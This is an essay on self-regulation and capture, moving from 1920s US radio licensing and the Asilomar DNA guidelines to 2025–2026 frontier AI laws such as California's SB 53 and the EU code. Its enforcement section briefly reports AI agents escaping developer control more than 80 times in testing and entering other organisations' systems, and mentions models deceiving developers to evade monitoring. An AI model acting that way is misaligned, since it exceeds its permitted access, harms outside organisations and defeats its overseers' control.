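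But the argument also depends on officials using these powers for the public's benefit. Officials who can exclude reckless newcomers can also protect existing firms from competition. Early American radio tests both parts, because between 1912 and 1928 broadcasters worked under a licensing scheme they had helped to design, then under almost no rules, and finally under a federal commission.

### Hoover's licences and the radio conferences

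Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 for ships and telegraph companies. Anyone who wanted to transmit across a state line needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, and each licence stated the station's wavelengths and hours. Congress did not anticipate the stations that began entertaining the public around 1920. Two of them on the same wavelength in the same city could drown each other out.

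Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, tried to refuse a licence to a company he expected to cause interference. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he had to grant the licence, though he could choose the wavelength. In *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, Hoover called the situation "simply intolerable" and wrote that his department had no adequate solution until Congress acted.

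Congress did not act for several years, so Hoover turned to the industry. At four national conferences between 1922 and 1925, manufacturers, broadcasters, amateurs and officials recommended how to divide the airwaves, and Hoover wrote much of their advice into licences. The industry helped make the rules and a government department administered them, so the scheme was partly self-organised. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, argues that the department in effect protected the first user of each wavelength, and that this kept order until 1926.

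The scheme gave established commercial stations a large advantage before any radio commission existed. Hoover consistently gave them the high-power licences and the clear channels, which they did not have to share. In 1925 his department stopped issuing new licences, so a newcomer had to buy an existing station. Commercial companies bought out some religious and educational stations, and the Chicago Tribune could afford stations that the Chicago Federation of Labor could not.

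### Zenith and the breakdown of 1926

The Zenith Radio Corporation had a licence to broadcast from outside Chicago for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. When Zenith broadcast at other times, on a wavelength its licence did not include, the government prosecuted. In April 1926, Judge Wilkerson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*. He held that Congress had not let the Secretary of Commerce add regulations of his own and had given him no standard for dividing hours between Zenith and General Electric.

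In July the Justice Department advised that Hoover had no power to assign wavelengths or to limit stations' hours and power, and he announced that he would stop trying. By the Supreme Court's later count, almost 200 new stations went on the air before Congress passed a new law the following February. They had little room. Radio Broadcast (1926), a magazine for enthusiasts, counted 92 channels, of which foreign stations needed 14. That winter the magazine reported below-normal Christmas sales of radios, blamed the interference, and pleaded for legislation.

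These events support the claim that only a state can bind everyone. Most broadcasters had accepted Hoover's scheme, but it collapsed once one company had shown that he could not punish those who ignored it. The events are weaker evidence that radio needed a commission, because the chaos came after the government stopped protecting stations' wavelengths. Hazlett argues that Hoover allowed the chaos to press Congress into legislating. Hoover had wanted a new law for years, but he had also just received legal advice that he lacked the power to continue, so his motive is uncertain.

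### A court recognises a right to a wavelength

Broadcasters soon tried another remedy, the courts. The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, had used a wavelength of 302.8 metres since December 1925. In September 1926 a competitor, WGES, moved onto or close to it, and the Tribune sued. Moultry summarises the arguments in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. The Tribune said it had used the wavelength for some time, spent heavily on the station, and built an audience of more than 500,000 who knew where to find it. Its opponents replied that nobody could own a wavelength, and that their signal was 40 kilocycles from WGN's and caused no interference.

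The judge sided with the Tribune and ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. In effect, he treated the wavelength like unclaimed land that belongs to whoever first settles and uses it. Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927) welcomed the precedent, though it came from a court of limited jurisdiction. It also reported that a New York station was preparing a similar suit.

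Congress stopped this right from developing much further. A joint resolution of December 1926, reproduced in the U.S. Code, limited new broadcasting licences to 90 days. It also required every applicant to waive any claim to a wavelength against the United States, though a station might still sue a rival.

### The commission and the reallocation of 1928

The Radio Act of February 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a licence if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". According to the Federal Judicial Center, the commission could license stations for up to three years and regulate their frequencies, power and hours. Unsuccessful applicants could appeal to a court, which had broad discretion to revise the decision.

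The new regulator did not immediately restore order. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* describes a commission that began work with no resources of its own and lost two members within a year. In 1928, Radio Broadcast printed complaints that a Chicago station continuously ruined the reception of WNYC in New York, and that a large Massachusetts station shared its wavelength with eight others.

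That March, Congress ordered the commission to divide licences, frequencies, hours and power as equally as possible among five zones. The commission's chairman, Ira Robinson, announced in June that "there must be fewer stations", as Radio Broadcast reported. The commission required 164 stations to show why they should keep their licences, and in November 1928 it moved most of the country's stations to new frequencies. This reduced interference, but it also meant the commission had to decide which stations got the best frequencies.

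Established stations and many listeners experienced the breakdown of Hoover's control in 1926 as chaos, but it also gave outsiders a chance to get on the air. The Chicago Federation of Labor finally built its own station that year. According to the court opinion published by Leagle, the station's first licence was for 610 kilocycles. The reallocation then moved it to a less useful frequency with limited hours. The commission refused to change the licence, and the court upheld the refusal.

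### Did radio need a commission?

The standard reading is that the state supplied order to radio. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court in 1943 that the spectrum could not accommodate everybody, and that regulation was as vital to radio as traffic control was to the car.

The economist Ronald Coase rejected this in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He pointed out that almost everything of value is scarce, and that the same land cannot be both a wheat field and a car park. Societies usually deal with this by giving someone an exclusive right to the land and letting people buy and sell that right. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes his list of those who might want a frequency, including the police, taxi companies, oil companies and broadcasters. Coase thought prices could allocate frequencies among them better than a commission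 could.

Suppose a station's owner earns 100 from a frequency and a newcomer could earn 150. If the owner can sell the right to use it, the newcomer will offer between 100 and 150, and the frequency will go to the more profitable user without any official needing to know either figure. Coase objected to a commission choosing the broadcasters, but his alternative still needs a state, because courts must define the right and punish trespassers.

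Hazlett (1987) argues in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that stopping interference requires someone to define which signals may go where, but not to judge who deserves to speak. Hoover understood the difference, since he suggested in 1925 that the federal government should allot wavelengths and let each community help decide who occupied them.

Coase believed that lawmakers had overlooked property rights. In a 1990 article with the same title as his working paper, Hazlett argued that they knew about this option and rejected it because a commission suited them better. In his account, established broadcasters accepted "public interest" conditions in exchange for protection from new competitors, while politicians gained influence over a powerful medium. That would explain why the government gave away licences. A station that gets a licence worth 100 for free stands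 to lose 100 if the regulator takes it away. An annual charge that reduced the licence's value to 10 would give the station much less reason to please the regulator.

Moss and Fein (2003) agree in *Radio Regulation Revisited* that lawmakers understood property rights, but think lawmakers had a better reason to reject them. In congressional debates, Moss and Fein found a persistent fear that a few owners would control political speech. Representative Luther Johnson argued in 1926 that the public would be helpless if a trust bought most of the powerful radio stations, whereas if it bought every newspaper, others could start new ones. Senator James Couzens worried that a single buyer could acquire Chicago's stations one at a time.

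The example above does not account for this fear. Suppose the newcomer already owns the town's only other station, and would earn the extra 50 by charging advertisers more once it has no competitor. The sale still goes ahead, because the price does not include the external harm to the town of losing its only independent station. Moss and Fein compare this to a market in votes, which would move votes to those who wanted them most and ruin the election.

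| Evidence | Coase: a mistake | Hazlett: a bargain with incumbents | Moss and Fein: fear of concentrated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In January 1926, months before the Tribune's suit, a senator proposed to rule out private claims to the airwaves | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Commercial broadcasters first suggested the "public interest" standard | Neutral | Fits | Awkward |
| The 1927 Act barred foreigners from holding licences and limited their voting shares to a fifth | Neutral | Awkward | Fits |
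| Congress repeatedly failed to adopt proposals to charge for licences | Fits | Fits | Neutral |
| The commission favoured commercial stations over religious and political ones | Neutral | Fits | Awkward |
| Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in full in 1934 | Against | Fits | Fits |

Coase's history is the weakest, as even Hazlett, who shares his preference for markets, concluded. The foreign ownership rule is the best evidence for Moss and Fein, because incumbents gain nothing from a law that leaves fewer people able to buy their stations. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats the 1934 re-enactment as key evidence of what Congress wanted. Lawmakers had watched the commission for seven years by then, so they probably approved of the results. But they could have approved because the system protected friendly broadcasters or because it had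 kept any one company from dominating radio.

It is unclear whether courts could have done the job, because interference often crossed state lines and any of the 36 pairs among the nine stations on the Massachusetts wave might have had a dispute. A rule of first use would have settled many of these disputes quickly, but it would have given the best frequencies permanently to whoever had started early. Auctions would have avoided this, but nobody seriously tried them for decades. When the government began to auction licences for mobile phones and similar services in 1994, it raised more than $20 billion in under two years without disorder on the airwaves. Congress excluded broadcasting from these auctions, so they did not test the fear about political speech.

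### Licence renewals as a hold over broadcasters

The commission soon used licence renewals to judge what stations broadcast. John Brinkley ran a hospital in Milford, Kansas, and prescribed medicines over the air to listeners he had never examined. Medical societies complained, and in 1930 the commission refused to renew his station's licence. The record of his appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *KFKB Broad. Assn v. Fed. Radio Commn* (1930), shows that a minority of commissioners would have given him a probationary licence if he stopped prescribing, which would have protected patients without closing the station.

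Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used his church's radio station to attack city officials and organisations. The station operated for only 23¼ hours a week, and Shuler dominated it (*Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n*, 1932). When the church applied to renew its licence in September 1930, many citizens objected. The Federal Radio Commission took the station off the air in 1931 (Orbison, 1975, *"Fighting Bob" Shuler and KGEF*). It objected to Shuler's attacks partly because it found them "sensational rather than instructive" (quoted in Hazlett).

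The Radio Act forbade censorship, but the appeals court upheld both decisions. It reasoned that the commission had considered a station's past conduct, as the public interest required, and had not censored any broadcast in advance. A station that expected to apply for renewal every few months could still tell from these decisions what to avoid broadcasting.

Brinkley's case shows why people want a regulator that can speak for outsiders, since his listeners could not judge his prescriptions. In Shuler's case the same power protected officials from a critic, which is closer to diversion than to capture. This danger predated the commission. In 1924, under Hoover's licences, regulators threatened a California station after it broadcast a speech in favour of private water rights. But the "public interest" standard gave officials broader grounds for such decisions, and was vague enough to cover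 both Brinkley and Shuler.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A state can give companies money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and help fix prices. If a rule costs 100 million households one dollar each and gives five companies $20 million each, every company has a reason to hire lobbyists, but no household has enough at stake to spend time fighting the rule.

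Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Radio also fits the theory, because the commission controlled entry. Hazlett cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of the profits of a major class of television stations came from the scarcity of licences.

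But an industry can benefit from a rule that it did not obtain, or from one that also helps the public. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the historian who wrote about radio, therefore proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone alleging capture should first state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

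Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Strong capture may call for abolishing the regulator, whereas a weakly captured regulator is worth repairing.

The 1927 Act probably does not meet this test. If the public interest meant many independent voices, Congress wrote the Act to serve it, and the broadcasters' support does not show that they diverted the Act to another purpose. The commission's conduct after 1928 comes closer to meeting the test. It favoured commercial stations with broad programming, and a few national networks came to dominate the air, although Congress had said it wanted diversity. The industry clearly benefited, as it had wanted to.

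Causation is still hard to establish. Moss and Fein point out that commissioners might have preferred the networks out of hostility to labour, admiration for big business, or a belief that bland commercial stations were unlikely to abuse their influence. Commissioners with any of these views would have reached similar decisions without pressure from the industry. This evidence supports at most weak capture, since listeners did get clearer reception.

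### Are AI companies shaping their own regulation?

Some critics accuse AI companies of promoting rules to keep competitors out, as Stigler would expect and as David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing in 2025. Other critics accuse the companies of keeping rules weak, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

Testing either accusation requires a view of the public interest. A modest view is that someone other than the developer should check whether a highly capable model endangers outsiders, and that this check should cover every developer of such models and spare companies whose models pose no such danger. People who think these risks are exaggerated, or that any delay does more harm, will reject this standard and may reach a different conclusion.

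By this standard, there is little evidence for the first accusation. The Californian and EU rules burden incumbents more than small newcomers, although a newcomer that grows will eventually face them too. Anthropic has supported binding rules, but its support shows at most what the company wants.

There is better evidence of intent for the accusation that companies weaken rules. In 2025 several large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, an October 2026 opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Sam Altman's preference for a "lighter touch" and his view that the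 world should accept some bad outcomes for the technology's benefits.

Companies do not always get what they lobby for. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The industry was also divided. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the ban, and in February 2026 his company gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In December 2025 President Trump gave the ban's supporters part of what they wanted by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order favoured companies that wanted fewer state rules, but lobbying may not have caused it, because Trump had his own reasons to oppose regulation.

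The executive order of June 2026 is a more precise case, because the final text cut government access from the draft's 90 days to 30. If officials need 90 days to test a model properly, the cut gave companies two months and left the public worse off. But officials may have decided that 30 days was enough, or that fewer companies would volunteer if the period were 90. To show capture, a critic would need evidence of who asked for the cut and why officials agreed.

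Companies may also try to choose their regulator. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making CAISI, the federal testing centre, the main American institution for overseeing AI. A Los Angeles Times column compares this to the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried's support in 2022 for having his industry regulated by an agency with too little money and too many other duties. The columnist also fears that the industry could control CAISI, because almost every AI company belongs to a related consortium on standards, but this is weak evidence of control, since academic research institutions belong to it too. OpenAI has not got the arrangement it proposed, because the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department still hold powers over frontier models.

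Who takes part in the discussions may matter more than what companies spend. The column quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who read the White House Accord as an agreement "not to give the public a voice". The Accord repealed no existing protection, so it moved policy away from the public interest only if it prevented a stronger law. Bills are still before Congress, so it is too early to judge whether it did.

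Officials can consult companies without being captured by them. Hoover needed broadcasters at his conferences because they knew which signals interfered with which, and AI officials need developers for similar reasons. But officials who hear mainly from developers may come to share their view of what is practical, even if nobody sets out to mislead them. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it can miss this kind of influence. Including outsiders in the discussions would reduce it, and would also reduce the related risk that a joint standards body could become a cartel. Publishing drafts, meeting records and companies' proposed wording would let others trace a change such as the cut from 90 days to 30.

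## When law adopts a field's own rules

Besides consulting an industry, officials can draw on its knowledge through codification, which means making rules that a field wrote for itself legally binding. This backs the insiders' expertise with state penalties. But the law may inherit gaps in the original rules, and companies may promise less once a court can hold them to the text.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

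In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying a gene from a cancer virus might escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments they thought most dangerous, which would have given bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Laboratories seem to have complied, although nobody could have punished them for carrying on. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, to write guidelines, so the scientists wanted government backing from the start.

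In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to match containment to risk. Experiments that seemed low-risk needed only ordinary precautions, while riskier ones needed sealed cabinets, controlled airflow, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including those on the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. By several accounts, a session in which lawyers explained who might be sued after an accident helped persuade the doubters.

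The NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Anyone who took NIH funding had to follow them. Institutions had to set up biosafety committees, and scientists who broke the rules could lose grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles lost grants after he put altered genes into two patients abroad without approval.

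Companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow the guidelines. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that would have covered everyone, but none passed. Many scientists lobbied against them, new findings made the risks look smaller, and the sponsors disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed this gap within its own borders. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard was planning a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, the city council secured a temporary halt to such work. It appointed a board of residents, including an engineer, a nurse and a philosopher. After hearing both sides for several months, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council's ordinance of February 1977 applied these rules to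 everyone in the city, including companies. The ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away, since many biotechnology firms later settled there.

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, as experiments accumulated without known harm. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary precautions. In 1981 David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the NIH kept them binding on the scientists it funded.

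### What the grants added and what the scientists left out

The scientists could agree to ask a laboratory to wait, but their agreement could not make waiting the better choice for a laboratory that expected its rivals to go ahead. Grant conditions could, without a new statute, because nearly every academic biologist depended on grants. Under those conditions, a laboratory that found its containment level burdensome had to persuade an NIH committee to lower it for everyone, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own policy. Outsiders therefore had some reason to believe that when the NIH relaxed the guidelines, it was responding to new evidence and not just to scientists' impatience with the rules.

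Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, so no agency can discipline them by withholding grants. A government that wants to bind them usually needs a statute, a contract or a licence. The biologists also had more reason to be careful, since they and their technicians would have been the first to catch an escaped infection. Their problem was closer to Case A of the five-lab example than much of AI safety is.

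Critics of Asilomar object mainly to its agenda. The organisers set aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, and invited few people from outside science. Sheldon Krimsky, the philosopher on the Cambridge board, and Susan Wright, in her history *Molecular Politics* (1994), both argued that the scientists had reduced a broad public question to a technical one about containment, which they were best placed to answer. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in less than four days, but it left the NIH guidelines with the same gaps. These mattered because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then building a secret weapons programme that would use the same techniques. A broader discussion might not have stopped the programme, but it might have made governments less ready to assume that the scientists had dealt with the danger.

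### What the AI laws take and what they add

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, openly builds on the developers' own rules. Lawmakers found that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework. This requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

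A framework must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the developer decides what its approach to each subject will be. For example, a company has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but could apparently comply with an approach that involves very little of it. It can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

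The law's main addition is a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework, though only the state's attorney general can sue. Developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, once enough auditors existed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes that the legislature removed this requirement. The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the bill a step forward but wanted stronger minimum standards and rigorous outside evaluation, according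 to Fortune (2025).

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final RAISE Act dropped this ban and requires a framework, using the same wording as California's law, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers in both states could have set a safety standard themselves, but chose to enforce whatever standard each company sets.

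| Law | What it takes from company frameworks | What it adds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Published frameworks, capability thresholds and reports on new models | Incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection, a ban on misleading statements | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | The same framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure of owners, an office that can write further rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
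| Illinois's act, January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same framework | An annual independent audit and a published summary | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code, enforceable since August 2026 | Frameworks, model evaluations and capability thresholds | A state-of-the-art standard, and powers to demand documents, test models and order corrections | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

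Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must send the report to the state and publish a redacted copy. This process is more open than the one under the White House Accord, whose auditors report to the company's board. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act, not whether the model is safe, and a developer with a vague framework will find the audit easier to pass.

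The EU's code goes furthest towards judging the content of the rules. Its ten commitments on safety and security apply only to the 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Signatories to the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they will often need measures that are "at least the state of the art", unless they can rule out the risk with less. If one company develops a better safeguard, the others may have to match it. SB 53 only requires a developer to keep its own commitments, even if its safeguards fall far behind those of other companies.

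Even this standard depends partly on what the industry chooses to do, because companies create most of the state of the art. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn that the Act's reliance on industry self-governance and the discretion it gives developers could weaken its limits on AI agents.

The laws also resemble Asilomar in what they leave out. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a weapon, an autonomous attack or crime, or a model's escape from control. Developers had already chosen much the same dangers for their own frameworks. The law excludes lawful federal government activity, including many military uses. California deals with some other harms, such as chatbots' effects on children, in separate laws.

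### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that its framework required for models with that rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report.

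Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company that misread its own policy risked embarrassment. Now it may be able to use an ambiguous sentence in that policy as a legal defence, so it benefits from its own unclear drafting. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 essentially requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

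SB 53 may also have influenced OpenAI's pause in August. No statute required the pause, but OpenAI's framework did, and by then California could penalise the company for breaking it. A $1 million penalty would hardly have outweighed the cost of two weeks' delay, but a public case brought just after the Hugging Face attack might have.

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on older law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. That law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community.

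SB 53 fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. Most of its definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, since a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

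California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, though it could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. The state also wants a judge to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its testing. The changes to testing could constrain OpenAI much more than a fine. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major lab had found, according to the Associated Press'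 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

States without a frontier AI law have acted too. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August 2026 in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight. A voluntary promise can therefore have legal consequences before any legislature writes it into law, because general law already forbids companies to deceive the public.

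In Europe the duties on developers applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office used one set of requests to ask developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

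### The federal attempt to displace state laws

While states were adopting these laws, some federal politicians were trying to stop them. After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties opposed it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

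An executive order cannot override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York and Illinois both completed their laws after the order. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Developers are unlikely to build separate models for them, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

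The effect of displacing these laws would depend on what replaced them. A federal law with the same duties would spare companies from having to file three sets of reports, and SB 53 already lets them meet its incident-reporting duty through an equivalent or stricter federal rule that the state has approved. Displacing the laws without a replacement would make the frameworks voluntary again and weaken the regulatory threat that gives companies a reason to keep them.

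California objects to federal displacement of state law, but its own SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian city therefore could not now do what Cambridge did in 1977.

### Have the laws raised the floor?

A law based on leading companies' practices should make the others catch up. The leading companies were already close to the EU's requirements before those requirements took effect. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a late draft of the code with the published policies of more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety measures, it found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents. But a company may promise less in such a passage than the code requires, and the passage doesn't show that the company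 keeps its promise.

xAI offers some evidence that law can set a minimum standard for companies that lag behind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to publish a safety framework. It had produced only a draft by February 2025, and it missed its own May deadline for the final version. In July it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code, and it published its framework in August. The approaching law may have led xAI to publish when two voluntary promises had not, although by then xAI was also releasing more capable models and facing more criticism.

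*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta refused to sign the code at all. Meta had published its own framework in February 2025 and remains subject to the Act. At least 30 companies had not published their training summaries after a year, which shows that many laggards do not comply with a duty that is not enforced, even if some of these companies were relying on the longer deadline for older models.

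The companies' treatment of manipulation is mixed evidence on whether the law sets a minimum standard. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers that its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. The EU's code, completed that July, made harmful manipulation one of the risks that signatories must assess, and Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September. The timing is consistent with DeepMind responding to the code, but the company had been studying manipulation for years and might have added it anyway. OpenAI signed the code, so it must now assess a danger that it had dropped from its main voluntary policy.

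California's minimum requirements are mainly for documents. The law can ensure that a company has a policy on securing its model weights, but not that the policy is good.

### Have leaders sunk to the legal minimum?

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 probably isn't a case of a leading company cutting back to the legal minimum, though it resembles one. It came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law requires no company to promise a pause. But a company cutting back to the legal minimum would presumably have weakened its existing safeguards, and Anthropic kept them. Anthropic also complained that governments had required too little of its rivals, whereas under the ceiling theory companies do less because the law makes doing more seem unnecessary.

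OpenAI's conduct also fits the theory poorly. The company paused training twice and then adopted internal safety reviews that no state law requires. These steps followed serious incidents, so they show only that the laws did not prevent companies from doing more than the laws required.

The EU's standard could make leading companies more or less open about their safeguards. A company that invents a cheap safeguard may want it to become the state of the art, since its rivals would then have to adopt it. A company testing an expensive one may keep quiet, in case a regulator later expects every company, including itself, to use it. Neither effect has yet appeared clearly in public documents.

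### One document for the law and another for everything else

There is better evidence of a split between legal and voluntary rules. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later it rewrote that policy.

The two documents now cover different risks. GovAI points out that the February revision removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the scaling policy, along with references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without making them a formal category. SB 53 includes all of these in its definition of catastrophic risk, so the legal document has to address dangers that the voluntary one no longer does. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the law sets a minimum and companies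 promise more.

Anthropic's voluntary policy still adds some public disclosure. GovAI notes that the risk reports the policy introduced contain roughly the information that companies must give regulators under SB 53 and the EU's code. California keeps the summaries it receives confidential and exempts them from its public records law, so Anthropic is publishing information that it could have given only to the state.

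It is less clear which promises the state can enforce. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and Anthropic could argue that this means only the compliance document. If that reading is correct, a company can choose which of its promises are binding by choosing which document to put them in. But the law also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that broke a voluntary promise while claiming to keep it could therefore still face a penalty.

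The NIH wrote the binding text itself, so scientists had no such choice. A legislature could deal with the problem by treating every safety commitment a company makes publicly as part of its framework, but companies might then make fewer commitments.

### Do enforceable promises lead companies to promise less?

Suppose a lab usually tests its models for ten weeks but expects to have a good reason to stop after six in one release out of five. Promising ten weeks instead of six earns it trust and recruits worth 3. If breaking the promise causes embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 5, the expected loss is 1, so the lab promises ten weeks. If a law raises the loss from breaking the promise to 20, the expected loss is 4, which is more than the lab gains, so it promises only six.

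The public may lose little at first, since the lab can still test for ten weeks most of the time, and people can rely on the smaller promise with more confidence. They lose more later if competition pushes the lab towards six weeks and it is no longer publicly committed to testing for longer.

California's $1 million penalty is trivial for a frontier developer and should not by itself change what companies promise, but a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion could owe the EU as much as $1.2 billion. California's suit adds another reason for caution, because Bonta treats OpenAI's safety assurances as evidence of deception. Company lawyers who read the complaint may well conclude that vague assurances carry the least legal risk.

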